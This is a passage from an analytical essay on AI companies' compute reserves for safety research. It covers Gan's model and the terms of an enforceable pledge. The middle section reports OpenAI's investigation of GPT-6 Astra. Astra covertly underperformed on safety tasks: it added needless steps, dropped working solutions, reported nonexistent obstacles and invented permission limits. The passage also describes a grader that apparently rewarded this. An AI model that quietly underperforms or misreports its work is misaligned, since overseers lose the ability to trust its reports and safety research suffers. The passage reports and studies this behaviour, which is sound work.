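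As a rough estimate from the same numbers, a complete pause of six weeks at the start would add about 0.12 to *S* and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 71 per cent, ignoring any danger during the pause itself. Anthropic has postponed one training run, which is much less than a complete pause. A six-week pause would be worthwhile on these assumptions, but it would not replace a lasting change in how companies use their compute.

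Gan also leaves out the commercial pressure that creates the need for a reserve. His model has one company, which has no interests of its own and follows the regulator's allocation. The model represents rivals only as a deadline, so customers can't switch to them. A real company that took away 22 per cent of its customers' compute might lose those customers. The model is therefore more useful for designing a rule that binds every company than for predicting what one would do voluntarily.

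### Committing before anyone knows what works

Regulators would have to set a reserve before they knew how productive safety research was. Gan tests how much this uncertainty worsens the outcome, using 13 versions of the technology. They differ in how quickly safety research produces knowledge, whether old findings still apply to stronger models, whether danger continues after the takeoff period, and whether safety research also improves capabilities. The regulator must choose one constant set of shares that stays within the limits on customers' losses and delays in every version.

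In the ten versions where safety research doesn't improve capabilities, the early choice does almost as well as a fully informed one. At the baseline budget, the difference is at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe probability. The regulator knows in advance how much service and time will be lost under each division of compute, because the productivity of safety research doesn't affect either. That productivity does affect how much danger remains, but it hardly changes which division is best within the budget.

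If safety research also advances capability, the reserve causes less delay and less harm to customers. A regulator who knew this could set a larger reserve, while one who had to allow for the possibility that it doesn't would leave part of the budget unused. The largest loss from not knowing is 5.9 points if customers can use all the released compute. The regulator could remove that loss by finding out whether safety research advances capability, but not by finding out whether it is weak. Ren and colleagues found that capability and safety scores often rise together, so regulators could easily misjudge the effect of safety research on capability.

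Gan's two encouraging results apply to different rules. The probability falls from 75 to 51 per cent only if a regulator who knows how the technology works varies the shares over time. The evidence that early commitment has little downside covers only constant shares, which lower the probability to 57.7 per cent when customers pay. The model provides no evidence that a single law could have both advantages.

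### Does compute buy safety research?

In Gan's model, a formula converts compute into knowledge. In practice, companies increasingly do this by running AI agents as researchers, which is how OpenAI intended to use the compute it promised to Superalignment. Anthropic tested this approach on a task scored by performance gap recovered, the measure Burns and colleagues had used, and its agents scored 0.97 out of a maximum of 1.

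That score is impressive, but it covers only one problem. According to gentic.news, Anthropic considered the problem "unusually well-suited for automation" because success was easy to measure. The agents worked in a simplified setting and optimised that score, so their methods may not transfer to training a commercial model. Most alignment questions have no comparable score, which makes research on them much harder to supervise.

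From 20 August, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps to safety projects, dropped working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, a test of whether models sabotage research, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. In September, Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety tasks it disliked.

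OpenAI's alignment team published its investigation on 4 November. The team prepared pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capability research. It scored the results against requirements that Astra couldn't see. Astra met about 10 per cent of them in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored almost the same on both versions, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

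The team next removed different groups of attempts to see what accounted for the gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* gives the results:

| Attempts removed | Gap between the two versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose written reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

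Most of the gap therefore came from attempts in which Astra neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back. Ethical doubt accompanied the poor work, but this comparison can't establish that the doubt caused it. In ordinary use by OpenAI's employees, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to silently withhold help in 0.25 per cent of safety requests and 0.11 per cent of capability requests. OpenAI regards such figures as a minimum because Astra may also hold back without writing it down.

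OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct alignment research as part of a plan. OpenAI's simplest explanation is excessive caution, since safety research often involves tasks that look dangerous, such as training a model to evade monitors. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which supports this explanation. Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Both points seem right, because a harmless motive doesn't make hidden failures easier to detect.

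The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One automated grader scored covert underperformance favourably compared with open refusal or full cooperation, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the gap. It also identified one set of training examples as the source of a tendency to invent permission limits. The gap disappeared when researchers subtracted the changes those examples had made to the model, but that adjustment isn't part of normal training, so the cause remains uncertain.

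If the simplest explanation is correct, training a product to refuse dangerous requests can damage the research meant to control its successors. Product-relevant safety work would then weaken long-horizon research without taking any processors from it, which is a different conflict from the competition for budgets. If the share of requirements met also measured research output, which it does only loosely, a 14.8 per cent reserve staffed by Astra would produce about as much as a 9.2 per cent reserve staffed by a model without the fault. In Gan's formula, that would halve the extra learning, from 36 to 18 per cent.

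OpenAI's researchers could switch to another model because they noticed the problem. A team with thousands of agents would be less likely to notice it, and might conclude that a promising method had failed. A compute reserve therefore needs a choice of models, regular comparisons like OpenAI's paired tasks, and people to check the work.

### What an enforceable pledge would have to specify

OpenAI's 2023 pledge could be read in several ways, some worth far more than others. A company that wanted to bind itself would have to settle at least six points in writing.

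| Term | What goes wrong if it is vague | A wording that could be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | The company chooses whichever total makes the share look largest | 10% of all compute used in the quarter, including compute for customers |
| Schedule | Most of the compute arrives at the end, or never | The minimum applies every quarter, with no postponement |
| Hardware | Researchers receive old machines that nobody else wants | The share counts calculations performed, and a fixed part must run on the newest machines |
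| Eligible work | Product safety fills the quota | Research on systems beyond the next release, with a published list of projects |
| Who decides | Managers preparing a launch refuse requests | The head of alignment research allocates the compute without their approval |
| Who verifies | Outsiders have only the company's word | Independent auditors see usage records and project plans, and publish their findings |

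The 10 per cent is only an example, and the right size depends on questions that Gan's model assumes away. The same percentage can also mean different amounts of compute, depending on whether it is a share of all compute or only of research compute. Gan's constant 14.8 per cent of all compute is about 23 per cent of the compute used for research of both kinds. The third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for would be about 18 per cent of all compute at Gan's starting shares, if research compute were split in the same way as the budget.

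A schedule has to balance early results against waste. Gan's model supports a large reserve at the start, but a new team may not be ready to use it, and other managers are likely to try to claim unused processors. The pledge could let the team lend spare compute to colleagues and recall it at short notice. Less compute would then sit idle, and the team would not have to go back to requesting it through the ordinary budget process.

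The definition of eligible work is the easiest term of a compute pledge to abuse. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its advanced models takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the activity being monitored. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute, 40 of them on tasks it must monitor. Monitoring would take about 8 more units, or 7.4 per cent of the new total. That is more than Gan's starting share for all safety research, and the company could count it towards its pledge without studying any future systems. Monitoring should therefore have its own compute budget, separate from the pledge.

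Reserved compute also needs a rule for work that improves safety and capability equally. Anthropic counted such work as capability work in its published figures, which removes one temptation to relabel projects. This rule would exclude some valuable research, including some interpretability work. A company could allow exceptions if auditors agreed and published the reason.

Auditors can already check part of this. Gan cites research showing that large quantities of compute are detectable, that monitoring chips can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from using one. None of these methods can show whether a training run is for alignment research or for a better product. That requires someone who understands the experiment and can question the people running it. Evaluators with employee-like access could do this, provided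 that the company couldn't remove their conclusions before publication, the way OpenAI removed some of METR's findings.

A precise pledge can still fail if nobody can enforce it. A company could write the terms into a contract with an outside body that had the right to sue, or into its charter, so that changing them required a vote. Either would protect the research if managers changed, but the company would still pay for work that its rivals could skip. Amodei argues that one company backing out of voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, and he wants federal law to set minimum requirements. A legal minimum for long-horizon research would make rivals pay too, but lawmakers would have to define that research precisely enough for a court to apply the definition.
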